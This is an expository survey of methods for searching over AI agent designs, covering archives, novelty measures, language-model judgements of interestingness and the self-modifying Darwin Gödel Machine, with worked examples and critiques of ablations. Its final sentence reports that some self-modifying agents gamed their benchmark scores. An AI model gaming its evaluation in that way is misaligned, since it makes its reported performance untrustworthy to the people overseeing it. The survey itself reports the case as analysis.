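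The experiment closest in size to a search over agents involved a real robot arm made of flexible pipes. Mouret and Clune were limited to 640 tests per run, so they used 64 niches, or ten tests for each. The arm did better in the difficult positions with MAP-Elites than with random sampling or a regular grid of joint angles, though they had too little data for reliable statistics. At ten tests per niche, a search that produces 200 agent designs could support about 20 niches, fewer than the 25 needed for two features with five intervals each.

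### Choosing the descriptor

*Quality Diversity* distinguishes features that are aligned with the score, meaning that new behaviour tends to bring higher scores, from features that aren't. In a maze, a robot's stopping point is aligned, but the direction it mostly faced during each fifth of its run is not. With four possible directions there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a search could produce all of them without any robot reaching the goal.

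An earlier study by the same group found that features unaligned with the score often slowed the discovery of passable solutions. Such features are still common in practice because the variety users want, like different body shapes, usually has little to do with the score.

The number of model calls per task is unaligned too. The list of tasks an agent solves is much better aligned, since an agent that solves a task no other agent can has achieved something. But it can't define a grid because there are too many possible lists. Ten tasks give 1,024, and sixty give more than a billion billion.

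*Quality Diversity* proposes driving the search with an aligned and an unaligned descriptor at the same time. In its version of MAP-Elites, each descriptor has its own grid, which supplies half of the parents. The search tries every child in both grids and may store it in one, both or neither. The paper reports that combining descriptors this way overcame some of the difficulties. For agents, one grid could separate cheap designs from expensive ones, and the other could separate them by the types of task they solve.

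A language model can also assign the niche, as in QDAIF, a method for generating varied stories. But Mouret and Clune acknowledge that a search with a fixed grid can't add new kinds of niche while it runs. If the meta agent invents a design that searches the web before answering, a grid based on the number of calls will put it in the same niche as an ordinary design that makes as many calls, and the search will discard it if it scores slightly lower.

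### How lucky designs hold a niche

A measured score is partly luck. If a design solves half of all tasks of some type, its score on *n* of them varies around 50 percent with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

For a design that truly solves half its tasks, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and about 3.5 points on 200. On 60 tasks, this design will score above 56 percent in roughly one test in six.

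The luck accumulates because a niche keeps the highest score recorded in it. Suppose ten designs compete for the same niche, and each has a true success rate of 50 percent. The best of their ten scores will average about 60 percent if each design is tested on 60 tasks, or about 55 percent on 200. A better design, with a true success rate of 55 percent, would have only about one chance in five of beating a recorded 60 percent on its own 60 tasks.

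Searches normally test all designs on the same tasks, which takes some of the luck out of the comparison. In Wang and colleagues' repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks, scores varied a little less than the formula would suggest. But when every design is tested on the same tasks, the winner may be the one that happens to suit them.

A search on scores alone has the same weakness, because luck also helps decide which design scores highest. Under MAP-Elites, every niche that many designs have competed for can hold one that won by luck, and the search has already deleted the designs that lost to it. B's removal, for instance, was close to a coin toss. A search that keeps every design can correct such a mistake later.

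Features are noisy too. A design that averages about ten calls might fall in the 3–9 niche in one test, where it would lose to A, and in the 10–29 niche in the next, where it would replace C.

The obvious remedy is to test again. Guo and colleagues describe methods that periodically take the winners out of the archive and re-evaluate them, and they use this approach in their own search for varied text and code. Retesting agents takes many model calls. One more pass over A, C, D and E on 60 tasks would take 3,420 calls, including 2,400 for D. It would reveal a design that had won its place by luck, but it wouldn't bring back the designs that the search had deleted.

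Keeping a runner-up in each niche would help with that. One variant in *Quality Diversity* gives each niche a second place, which a design that scores lower than the winner takes with a probability of 30 percent, however low its score. B would have had a reasonable chance of staying under that rule. The variant was meant to preserve stepping stones and genetic variety, but a second place also gives some protection against a winner that scored well by luck.

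### Versions for agents and prompts

AgentBreeder, by Rosser and Foerster, applies the principle to multi-agent designs, in which several model-driven agents work on a task together. It groups designs by similarity and keeps the best of each group. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that the search improved safety by 79.4 percent. That figure covers the whole search, so it doesn't show how much the grouping contributed. It does show that "best" doesn't have to mean the highest success rate on tasks.

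GEPA, a prompt-improvement method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, keeps every candidate that is best on at least one task instead of sorting candidates into groups. Each task works like a small niche, so a design with a low average score can stay if it solves a task the others fail. In the invented archive, B would stay if it solved one task that A, C, D and E all failed. D would also have to solve a task the others failed, because, unlike in the grid, making forty calls would not be enough.

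This kind of rule needs a tie-breaker when tasks are scored pass or fail, because many designs will tie for best on the easy ones. The usual solution is to drop a design if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The remaining designs form the Pareto front. *MOAE* (2026) bases its search over agents on preserving such a front when there are several objectives.

The weakness of judging designs task by task is that a single task is a very noisy test. A design that solves each of twenty hard tasks one time in twenty has a 64 percent chance of solving at least one of them in a single round of testing. If no other design has solved that task, the design stays in the archive. Averaging over all the tasks would remove most of this luck.

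Dominated Novelty Search also compares designs with their neighbours without drawing boundaries. For each candidate, it measures the average distance to the nearest few candidates that score higher. Candidates far from any better one rank highly, and the top scorer is always kept. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to evolve language models by merging existing ones, so its search changes the model itself, not the code around it.

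With the number of calls as the descriptor and only the single nearest better design counted, the invented archive gives:

| Design | Nearest design with a higher score | Distance in calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | always kept |
| D | C | 28 |
| C | B | 7 |
| E | A | 3 |
| B | A | 1 |

If the archive has room for four designs, it drops B and keeps the other four, as in the grid, but nobody has to decide where one niche ends and the next begins. This method also fixes a fault of pure novelty search, which could reject a new top scorer for being too similar to the old one. D is as safe from removal as before, though, because no better design makes nearly as many calls.

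Dai and colleagues avoid that last problem by using a more aligned descriptor, the list of tasks each model solves. They also remove models that produce gibberish before the comparison starts. They score a team of three or eight evolved models by the share of questions that at least one member gets right. Across four families of models, the evolved teams beat one ordinary model asked the same question three or eight times by an average of 2.45 and 2.04 percent, respectively. Nearly all of that lead came from one family, DeepSeek V1. In the other three, the evolved teams ranged from 1.04 percent behind to 1.54 percent ahead, so repeating the question to an ordinary model achieved most of what they did.

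A search can also exclude expensive designs from the start. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a search for agent designs on 30 competition mathematics problems with a limit of ten model calls per problem. The highest-scoring design made seven calls, and another got comparable results with all ten. The same limit would have excluded C and D before they took up any parent slots. It would also have excluded any good design that needs twelve calls, so it makes sense mainly when the user would never pay for one. With only 30 problems, the standard error is about 9 points at a true success rate of 50 percent, so the seven-call design can't be reliably ranked above the other.

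### Filters against near-duplicates

Some searches don't use niches and reject only designs that are almost identical to one they already have. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, tested what such a filter contributes. A language model wrote neural architectures for image recognition over 22 cycles, and after each cycle the researchers trained the model further on the new architectures that scored well enough and passed the filter.

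With the filter, the process added 455 distinct architectures to the collection. Without it, near-copies took up the space and the process added only 220. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 42.3 percent with the filter and 42.0 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. Keeping the filter but removing the minimum accuracy requirement left variety intact, with 470 distinct architectures, but lowered average accuracy to 38.5 percent.

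It is unclear how far this applies to agents. Khalid and colleagues measured accuracy after a single round of training, and they changed the model that wrote the designs, whereas a search over agent designs keeps that model frozen. Twice as much variety might also have helped in a longer search, but there is no sign of this in their figures within 22 cycles.

Because the filter compares code, it can reject a change to how a design works and accept a change of names. It breaks each program into overlapping runs of ten tokens (words, numbers and symbols), then divides the number of runs two programs share by the number that occur in either. Above 0.9, it treats the newer program as a duplicate. Suppose the short self-criticising design described earlier has 300 tokens. Raising its limit on rounds would change one token and leave the similarity at about 0.93, so the filter would reject the new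 version. Renaming the critic in eight separate places would lower the similarity to about 0.57, so the filter would accept it. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that programs which do the same thing in a different style may count as new.

*T-GADE* (Ogawa and Mori, 2026) searches for programs that pack items into bins, and treats the ban on duplicates and the reward for variety as separate settings. The search minimises the average error minus *T* times a measure of how differently the programs behave, so a higher *T* gives more weight to variety. In runs that allowed only one program for each recorded score, results on the training problems were best at *T* = 0, with no reward for variety. In runs that allowed copies, *T* = 0 filled the whole population with copies of the best program, and a small positive *T* did better.

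The two families also differed in how often the population was updated, so the comparison is confounded, but it suggests that much of the benefit of a diversity reward may come from preventing copies, which a simpler rule can do. A ban on equal scores would be too crude for agents, because two very different designs can solve the same number of tasks. Ogawa and Mori also found that at intermediate values of *T*, more than half of the improvements descended from programs that were not the best at the time. Runners-up were therefore useful parents, but a grid with one place per niche discards runners-up like B.

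## The case for asking a language model what is interesting

Novelty search, niches and duplicate filters all need a person to decide in advance what counts as different. If that person chooses the number of model calls, the archive keeps expensive failures such as design D. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed asking a language model what is interesting instead. Its co-authors include Lehman and Stanley, who introduced novelty search, so part of the criticism of novelty measures comes from the people who invented them.

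Asking a language model what is interesting has worked well for choosing what a game-playing program should practise next. Hu, Lu and Clune then applied the idea to agent design in Meta Agent Search, but there is much less evidence that asking for interesting designs has any effect there.

### Why a formula for novelty falls short

Zhang and colleagues consider a program that keeps learning new skills indefinitely. It has infinitely many tasks to choose from, and most are too hard for it. Older methods pick tasks on which the program is currently improving, but these can include many pointless ones. A household robot could keep improving forever at laying out cutlery in slightly different arrangements and never learn to cook.

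Zhang and colleagues think that scoring tasks with a formula for novelty or worth always goes wrong because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For example, a program rewarded for novelty can produce thousands of solutions that differ on the surface and are all trivial.

People are much better at recognising an interesting task than at saying what makes it interesting. They also often write about what they find interesting or boring, and language models learn from that writing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a language model contains a usable version of this human judgement, which they call a model of interestingness.

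They acknowledge that a model's judgment is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. They expect that a task generator trained to score well with the model would eventually find tasks that score well without being interesting, and they suggest periodically correcting the model with new human ratings. They therefore claim only that a model's judgment is harder to satisfy with trivial variety than a formula is.

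### How OMNI combines learning progress with a verdict

OMNI picks practice tasks for a program that learns by trial and error. It does so in three steps:

1. It estimates learning progress on each task. It keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind, and takes the absolute difference between them after a correction that gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A large gap means that the program is getting better at the task or is forgetting it. Tasks with larger gaps get higher sampling weights.
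2. It gives a language model a description of the environment, a list of the tasks the program already does well, and some examples of good choices. The model then labels the other tasks as interesting or boring.
3. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

The factor of 0.001 almost excludes anything the model calls boring. Suppose we apply step 3 to the invented archive, using the novelty scores from the section on novelty search in place of learning progress. A search that picked parents in proportion to those scores would pick D 67 percent of the time. If a model called D boring, D's share would fall to 0.2 percent, and C would lead with 48 percent. But if the model wrongly called B boring as well, B would practically disappear from the search. In OMNI such a mistake need not be permanent, because the model's prompt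 lists the tasks the program has mastered so far, and the model may judge a task differently when that list changes.

### What removing the verdict does

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with learning progress alone, which is the same method without the language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. They used three simulated worlds and repeated every experiment ten times. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, BabyAI is a small grid of rooms with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counts as learned once the agent's success rate reaches 20 percent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 percent in AI2-THOR.

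| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Agents trained with OMNI learned more of the boring tasks in Crafter too, roughly 68 compared with 46 for learning progress alone (the first row minus the second), although OMNI hardly ever selected those tasks for practice. An agent that has learned to collect wood can presumably collect six pieces without much extra training.

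The Crafter test was fairly easy for the model, though. Zhang and colleagues chose the 15 interesting tasks themselves and made the 90 boring ones by changing a number, as in "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 tasks that the program could never complete. The model only had to recognise padding that a person could describe in one sentence. OMNI also beat learning progress alone when the padding was synonyms ("gather wood") or two tasks joined together, so its advantage did not depend on one kind of repetition.

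OMNI also tests an oracle, a stand-in for an ideal judge, and reports that the method performed almost as well with the language model as with the oracle. This is good evidence that the model's judgements were sound in Crafter and BabyAI. But a hand-built judge would also have worked in those two environments, so the case for the language model has to rest on settings where nobody can write an oracle.

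The kitchen is closer to such a setting because its tasks are unlimited. GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training, such as slicing a potato with a knife or finding the coffee machine. The two rival methods got randomly generated tasks, which could have up to ten conditions in sequence. Most of these tasks were far too hard. GPT-4 was asked for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so the gap between 13 tasks and 2 may come mainly from learnability.

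### How OMNI-EPIC filters new tasks

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method so that the model writes each task's simulated world as code. It also uses the model's judgement twice, and keeps an archive:

1. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the archived tasks most similar to it, including ones that the robot failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
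3. A model writes code for the world and the reward. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. A model compares the new task with its closest neighbours in the archive. If it finds the task uninteresting, the system discards it and starts again.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task. Solved tasks go into the archive. The system revises unsolved ones a few times and then stores them as failures.

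Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for including step 4 even though the model in step 2 has already tried to be interesting. The model in step 2 sees only a small part of the archive, so it can repeat something it hasn't seen. Judging a finished proposal is also often easier for a model than producing a good one. They compare the two steps to how researchers get ideas from the few papers they know and then check the literature before publishing.

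The first ablation removed interestingness by deleting the request for it from the prompt in step 2 and skipping step 4. A second ablation removed the archive. The full system beat both on two measures.

One thing Faldor and colleagues measured was the variety of the tasks. They turned each task's description and code into a point on a plane and counted how many squares of a grid contained at least one point. They did not train any robots for this measurement and assumed that every task could be solved. They report a significant difference at p < 0.05, but with three runs of each version, the exact form of their test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other, so the result suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one.

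The other measure counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated interesting. Faldor and colleagues ran each version five times with real training, and the count kept rising for the full system. This is partly circular, because the full system had already discarded the tasks that a model rated uninteresting. Asking people which tasks were interesting would have given an independent count. Faldor and colleagues did run a study with 50 participants, but it tested how well the system detected whether a robot had solved a task. Participants agreed with the system 72.7 percent of the time.

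The ablation removed both the instruction to the generator and the filter, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. In the one training run the paper describes in detail, the robots solved 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the filter rejected only one. If that run is typical, the instruction accounted for most of the effect.

### How Meta Agent Search asks for interesting designs

Hu and colleagues cite OMNI as a model for their approach, and Clune is an author of both papers and of *OMNI-EPIC*. OMNI searches for practice tasks, which are useful if the program learns something from them, whereas Hu and colleagues search for agent designs, which have to score well on a benchmark.

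The main prompt instructs the meta agent to maximise performance by proposing interestingly new agents, and to look in the archive for lessons and stepping stones. It also encourages the meta agent to borrow from academic papers, including those from other fields, and tells it in capital letters to think outside the box. The meta agent replies with its reasoning, a name for the design and the code.

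The meta agent then checks its own work in two rounds. According to the paper's description of the algorithm, the purpose of both rounds is novelty, but only one of the prompts deals with it. In that round, the meta agent must suggest another design if it decides that its proposal is not innovative compared with the archived ones. It must also fix mistakes and improve performance. In the other round, it only revises the code using a list of common errors.

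The search then runs the design on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it. Finally, the design goes into the archive with its score, however low, and the next round begins.

Meta Agent Search uses a weaker judgement of interestingness than OMNI in three respects. The meta agent judges its own designs, and may be inclined to approve them. If it finds a proposal uninteresting, it only rewrites it, so no design is kept out of the archive for being dull. The judgement is also never turned into a number or a weight, so it can't change how often the search returns to an old design.

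### What the search found in 2024

The results are dated because the models are old. GPT-4 wrote the designs and GPT-3.5 ran them, for 30 rounds on each of four question-answering benchmarks and 25 rounds on ARC, a set of visual puzzles. A run on one of the four benchmarks cost about $300, and a run on ARC cost about $500.

The largest gain was in multilingual mathematics, where the best discovered design solved 53.4 percent of the questions. The best hand-made design, a debate between several copies of the model, solved 39.0 percent. In reading comprehension the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. On the other two benchmarks, general knowledge and graduate-level science, the lead was three or four points, with overlapping margins of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions and that no change to the code around it could help.

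Some of the designs worked on tasks they had not been developed for. The best mathematics design scored 69.5 percent on another set of school mathematics problems, compared with 43.6 percent for the best hand-made design. A design fitted only to the quirks of one benchmark would not have scored so well on the second set.

On ARC the best discovered design scored 13.7 percent and the best hand-made one 8.0 percent. The paper chose its top three ARC designs by their accuracy on the test puzzles themselves, which inflates their scores because designs that got lucky on those puzzles were more likely to be chosen. When Hu and colleagues ran the top design, the one described earlier that can make 41 calls per puzzle, on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, it solved 38.7 percent. That was slightly less than the 39.3 percent solved by the simple hand-made design that criticises and revises its own answer.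 Another discovered design, with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, reached 48.3 percent. They infer that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because it was bad at judging its own answers. A design can therefore look inventive mainly because it works around the faults of one model.

Hu and colleagues did not run the search without the request for interesting designs, so their results don't show what effect it had. Their one ablation emptied the starting archive, which normally contains the hand-made designs. The search then did worse on three of the benchmarks but much better on mathematics, scoring 67.5 percent instead of 53.4. They think the lack of examples led the meta agent to explore more widely.

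That may be right, but chance could also explain much of the gap. The paper's margins of error (about 3.5 points in mathematics) come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much the result would vary from one search to another. El and colleagues repeated their searches and report spreads of 2 to 8 points across three runs on the same mathematics benchmark, depending on which old designs the meta agent could read.

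### Did the best design combine earlier ideas?

Hu and colleagues also present the ARC run as an example of stepping stones. The 41-call design gets feedback on each draft from running the code, a simulated human reviewer, and three "experts" on efficiency, readability and simplicity. Looking back through the run, Hu and colleagues found diverse feedback in a design from round 5, expert evaluation of particular traits in one from round 11, and the simulated human in one from round 12. None of these designs scored well when it appeared, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the final design combined them.

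If they are right, this is what supporters of archives hope for. But they reached this reading after the fact, by noticing resemblances in a single run. The meta agent could see the three designs from rounds 5, 11 and 12, but it might have assembled the same design without them. Self-criticism, debate and pooling answers from several attempts were already in the starting archive. Giving a model an expert role was a published technique that GPT-4 probably knew, and the prompt told it to draw on the literature.

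A controlled test would restart from the archive as it stood after round 12 and continue the search many times, both with those three designs visible to the meta agent and with them hidden. If the combined design, or one as good, appeared only when they were visible, that would be good evidence for the stepping-stone account. A full run cost $500, so a test with enough repetitions would have been expensive but feasible.

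### What the meta agent gains from its archive

El and colleagues varied how much of the archive the meta agent could read, which comes close to that test on the four question-answering benchmarks. Their setup copies that of Hu and colleagues, with the same benchmarks, the same kinds of model and 30 rounds, so it is also a rough replication. All the figures are for held-out questions. They are percentages, except for reading comprehension, which is scored out of 100 with partial credit.

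| Benchmark | Hu and colleagues: best hand-made | Hu and colleagues: search | El and colleagues: best starting design | El and colleagues: whole archive visible | El and colleagues: only starting designs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| General knowledge | 65.9 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
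| Science | 31.6 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The lead in mathematics shrank from 14.4 points to 2.8 when the meta agent could see the whole archive, as it does in Meta Agent Search. The lead was 13.4 points when the meta agent could not see its own earlier designs. In these runs GPT-4 didn't need the discovered designs to produce good new ones, since thirty separate attempts at improving on the same seven starting designs were at least as good.

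El and colleagues describe the revisions after each proposal as fixing format and bugs, and don't mention a novelty check. This weakens the comparison, because their search may have pushed less hard for new ideas than Meta Agent Search did. They also didn't use ARC, so they can't rule out that the combination of ideas there was real.

Showing the meta agent the whole archive also led to more bad designs. In mathematics, the best design from each run averaged 41.4 percent on the questions used during the search, and the top fifteen averaged 22.4. When the meta agent saw only the starting designs, the figures were 56.2 and 39.8. This fits the earlier suspicion that much of the variety in the whole-archive condition came from failed designs. The long prompt may have confused the meta agent, the weak designs in it may have served as bad examples, or the demand to differ from a growing list may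 have driven it towards odd ideas. The experiment can't separate these causes.

El and colleagues also measured coverage, here the share of questions that at least one of the 90 designs from three runs answered correctly. It was 94.2 percent with the whole archive visible, 95.9 with only the starting designs and 94.4 with only the seven top scorers. These high figures do not prove that the designs have complementary skills, because two of the benchmarks are multiple choice and 90 agents guessing at random among four answers would cover practically every question. Coverage in mathematics is more informative because the answers are hard to guess, and it was lowest with the whole archive, at 89.1 percent against 95.3 with the starting designs.

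Designs from the whole-archive condition were also the most expensive to run, and the cost of producing each new design rose steadily as the prompt got longer. Even in the best condition, the search recovered its cost on only two of the four benchmarks, and only after about 15,000 questions.

Earlier, Faldor and colleagues gave the task generator only a small group of related tasks, mainly because the models of the time could not handle longer prompts. They also suspected that partial knowledge helps creativity, as it may for scientists who haven't read everything in their field. Later models can handle much longer prompts, so the penalty that El and colleagues found may have shrunk.

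There is some indirect support for pushing meta agents to explore. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) gave AI agents a time limit to develop another agent, and analysed what separated good attempts from bad ones. The weaker meta agents often settled early on a minimal design and stopped improving it. A prompt requiring something new might have kept them going. However, the successful ones thought longer between tests and tested less often, which suggests care more than a preference for novelty.

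### ShinkaEvolve's check before testing

A model can also answer a narrower question, which is whether a new design really differs from an old one. *ShinkaEvolve* uses a model for this, in a search over programs that includes agent designs. The check comes after the meta agent has written a program and before the search pays to test it:

1. A separate model converts the part of the code that the search may change into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pieces of code get similar lists.
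2. The search compares this list with those of the other programs in the same island. Islands are groups of programs that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.
3. If the highest similarity is at or below a threshold, for example 0.95, the program goes on to testing.
4. If it is above the threshold, a language model reads the code and decides whether the program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the search rejects it and asks for another.

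Asking a language model whether a design is new takes far fewer model calls than testing the design. In ShinkaEvolve's search for agents that solve competition mathematics, each design answered 30 problems three times, so testing a design that makes seven calls per problem took 30 × 3 × 7 = 630 model calls. The novelty check takes one embedding and at most one further call, so it saves model calls overall even if it catches a duplicate only once in several hundred proposals.

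Using the model for close cases also fixes one fault of filters that look at code alone, because a model given both programs can detect that a tiny edit, such as a higher limit on rounds, will change how the agent behaves. It doesn't help when a program rewrites an old one in a new style, because their similarity score can fall below 0.95, in which case the model isn't consulted. A program that duplicates one in another island can also go undetected.

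A mistaken rejection does more harm in ShinkaEvolve than in Meta Agent Search, where the meta agent can revise its idea. ShinkaEvolve discards the program without scoring it, so a small change that would have raised the score by ten points can be lost if the model judges it trivial. The reliability of these judgements is therefore important, but none of these papers compares a model's judgements of agent designs with people's.

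ShinkaEvolve found a record solution for packing 26 circles into a square after testing only 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. But the novelty check was only one of three components that could have produced the saving. The system also used a new way of choosing parents, partly inspired by the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a method for picking which language model writes each change.

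A later comparison was less favourable to ShinkaEvolve. *ExpEvolve* (2026) tested several systems on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size. ShinkaEvolve reached 462 on average, while the paper's own method reached 582 in one configuration and 526 in another. A third method reached 582 and 413 in the same two configurations. The search configuration thus mattered about as much as the choice of method, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty check.

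## The case for keeping every design and favouring little-used parents

ShinkaEvolve does not test a program that looks too much like an old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which partly inspired ShinkaEvolve's parent selection, has no such check. It stores every design that still works, however poor or unoriginal, and relies on parent selection to favour designs that score well and have few children.

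A search that keeps every design never has to delete one after a single noisy test. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, are more worried about the search getting stuck. They argue that a search which keeps changing a single agent can reach a point where no change helps, while an archive lets it return to an older agent that may prove useful long after its discovery.

### How an agent rewrites itself

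The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a real agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes on benchmarks. Each coding agent modifies its own code, without a separate meta agent, on the assumption that getting better at programming also makes an agent better at reprogramming itself.

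The search starts with one simple agent, which can run shell commands and can view or overwrite whole files. One turn goes like this:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent tries to make this change to its own code, which produces the child.
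4. The search tries the child on ten tasks. If the child doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the search discards it.
5. Any other child goes into the archive, whatever its score. Most get fifty further tests first, and the most promising get more.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 children on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problems that people reported in Python software, and Polyglot uses programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the children worked, so the archive ended with about forty agents.

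### The formula for choosing parents

Almost all the selection happens in step 1. For a design with score α and *n* working children, the search calculates

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + *n*)

weight = s × h.

A design's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The factor s rises with the score along an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 at a score of 0.50. The factor h starts at 1 and falls to a half after one working child and to a tenth after nine. Zhang and colleagues call h a novelty bonus. They adapted the rule from Go-Explore, an earlier method for learning video games that tends to return to situations it has seldom visited.

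Here are the chances for the invented archive, with a last column for the same formula without h.

| Design | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Chance | Chance without h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 8% | 39% |
| B | 0.48 | 0 | 0.450 | 1.00 | 0.450 | 70% | 35% |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 9% | 9% |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.018 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 3% | 1% |
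| E | 0.35 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.33 | 0.061 | 10% | 14% |

The bonus mostly helps B, which nearly matches A in score and number of calls. By contrast, novelty search ranked B fourth of five, and a grid of niches deleted it. Favouring B is sensible if A has proved hard to improve after nine children.

The formula also limits the effect of an unlucky score. Suppose a design truly solves half of all tasks but scores one standard error too low on 60 of them. Its recorded score is then about 0.435, and it loses about a third of its weight. If the search always built on the top scorer, the same bad luck could leave the design with no chance of having children.

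The benefit of choosing a good parent varies. In each of four pools, Wang and colleagues identified the parent whose children scored highest relative to it. On coding tasks, those children gained an average of 4.0 points with one harness and 1.5 with the other. On general tasks, they gained 19.6 points with one harness and lost 2.0 with the other, so in that last pool no choice of parent would have produced an average gain.

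### Neglect and novelty

The term "novelty bonus" is misleading because h doesn't measure what a design does. It depends only on how many working children the design has, and designs with fewer get a larger bonus. B and D both get the full bonus, although B behaves almost exactly like A and D behaves like nothing else in the archive.

Giving more children to little-used parents does not guarantee new ideas. In one run of *Organon*, on a programming-contest problem, the agent in charge of the search revised its own rule for choosing parents four times. It noticed that spreading the choice among the leading candidates had not made the ideas more varied, so it added a mode that picked parents from outside the top three. When the next breakthrough came from a child of the leader, the agent restricted this mode to times when the leader had stalled.

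The formula can even favour near copies. If a childless design with weight s produces one child with the same score, the parent's weight falls to s/2 and the child's is s, so the family's total rises to 1.5s. After nine such children, the total is s/10 + 9s = 9.1s. Under novelty search, the nine copies would have lowered one another's novelty scores.

The table above doesn't show this effect, because the invented archive leaves out A's nine children, which the Darwin Gödel Machine would have stored. If each had scored 0.46, and we leave out the children of C and E, A's children together would have had 85 percent of the chances and B only 11 percent.

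This isn't necessarily a fault, since a family gets a large share only if its members score well. Zhang and colleagues point to agent 24 in their SWE-bench run, whose changes many later agents built on, as an example of the archive working as intended. But the formula can't distinguish a family with many good ideas from one with nine versions of the same idea.

The formula also counts only working children, so if B's children all break, B keeps its full bonus and the search keeps choosing it seven times out of ten. Nearly half of all children break, so one broken child is weak evidence against a parent, but eight in a row would be a strong sign that something is wrong with it. The agent in the *Organon* run at one point demoted parents whose recent attempts hadn't improved on them, which would deal with this problem.

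Another gap appears when the search creates several children at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine draws two parents at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, and can draw the same parent more than once. In the invented archive, both parents in a pair would be B about half the time. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), which evolves agents that write computer-checked mathematical proofs, uses the same 1/(1 + *n*) factor but also counts children that haven't been tested yet. With that change, the chance of drawing B twice would fall to 38 percent.

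### How much chance weak designs get

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that every agent keeps a non-zero chance of selection, so that any path to improvement remains open "given sufficient compute". For a weak design the chance soon becomes tiny. In an archive with forty childless designs that score 0.45, D would have about a 0.1 percent chance of selection per draw and about a 9 percent chance of being selected at least once in 80 draws. The archive stores D but hardly ever uses it, so in practice the rule mainly gives opportunities to designs slightly below the best.

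This changes as scores rise, because the midpoint of the S-curve stays at 0.50. A score of 0.90 gives an s only 11 percent higher than a score of 0.70, so among strong agents the chance of selection depends almost entirely on the number of children. Later systems use a moving midpoint. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues set it to the average of the three highest scores in the archive. With that average at 0.85, an agent at 0.90 gets 3.4 times the weight of an agent at 0.70. The moving midpoint makes little difference in the invented archive, where B's chance becomes 67 percent.

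*RSI-Opt* (2026), which searches for agents that design model-training algorithms, instead compares each score with the archive's median. It stores every valid child, even those that score below their parent, and lowers a parent's chances of being selected again as it produces more children.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the tasks used during the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so nearly a third of the gain on the search tasks didn't carry over to the full benchmark, which is normal when an agent is chosen for having the best of many noisy scores.

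Much of the improvement was real, though. The SWE-bench winner could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task, from which a model picked the best. It solved 28.9 percent of tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark the search hadn't used. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one in the search, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The Polyglot winner transferred less well to other models, beating the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points.

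The evidence that weak designs helped comes from the ancestry of the best-scoring agent on SWE-bench. At iterations 4 and 56, an agent in that line scored lower than its parent, but the search kept building on the line and eventually produced an agent better than all its predecessors. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory, argues that simpler hill-climbing might have discarded such ancestors. The post also reports that some agents gamed their scores.

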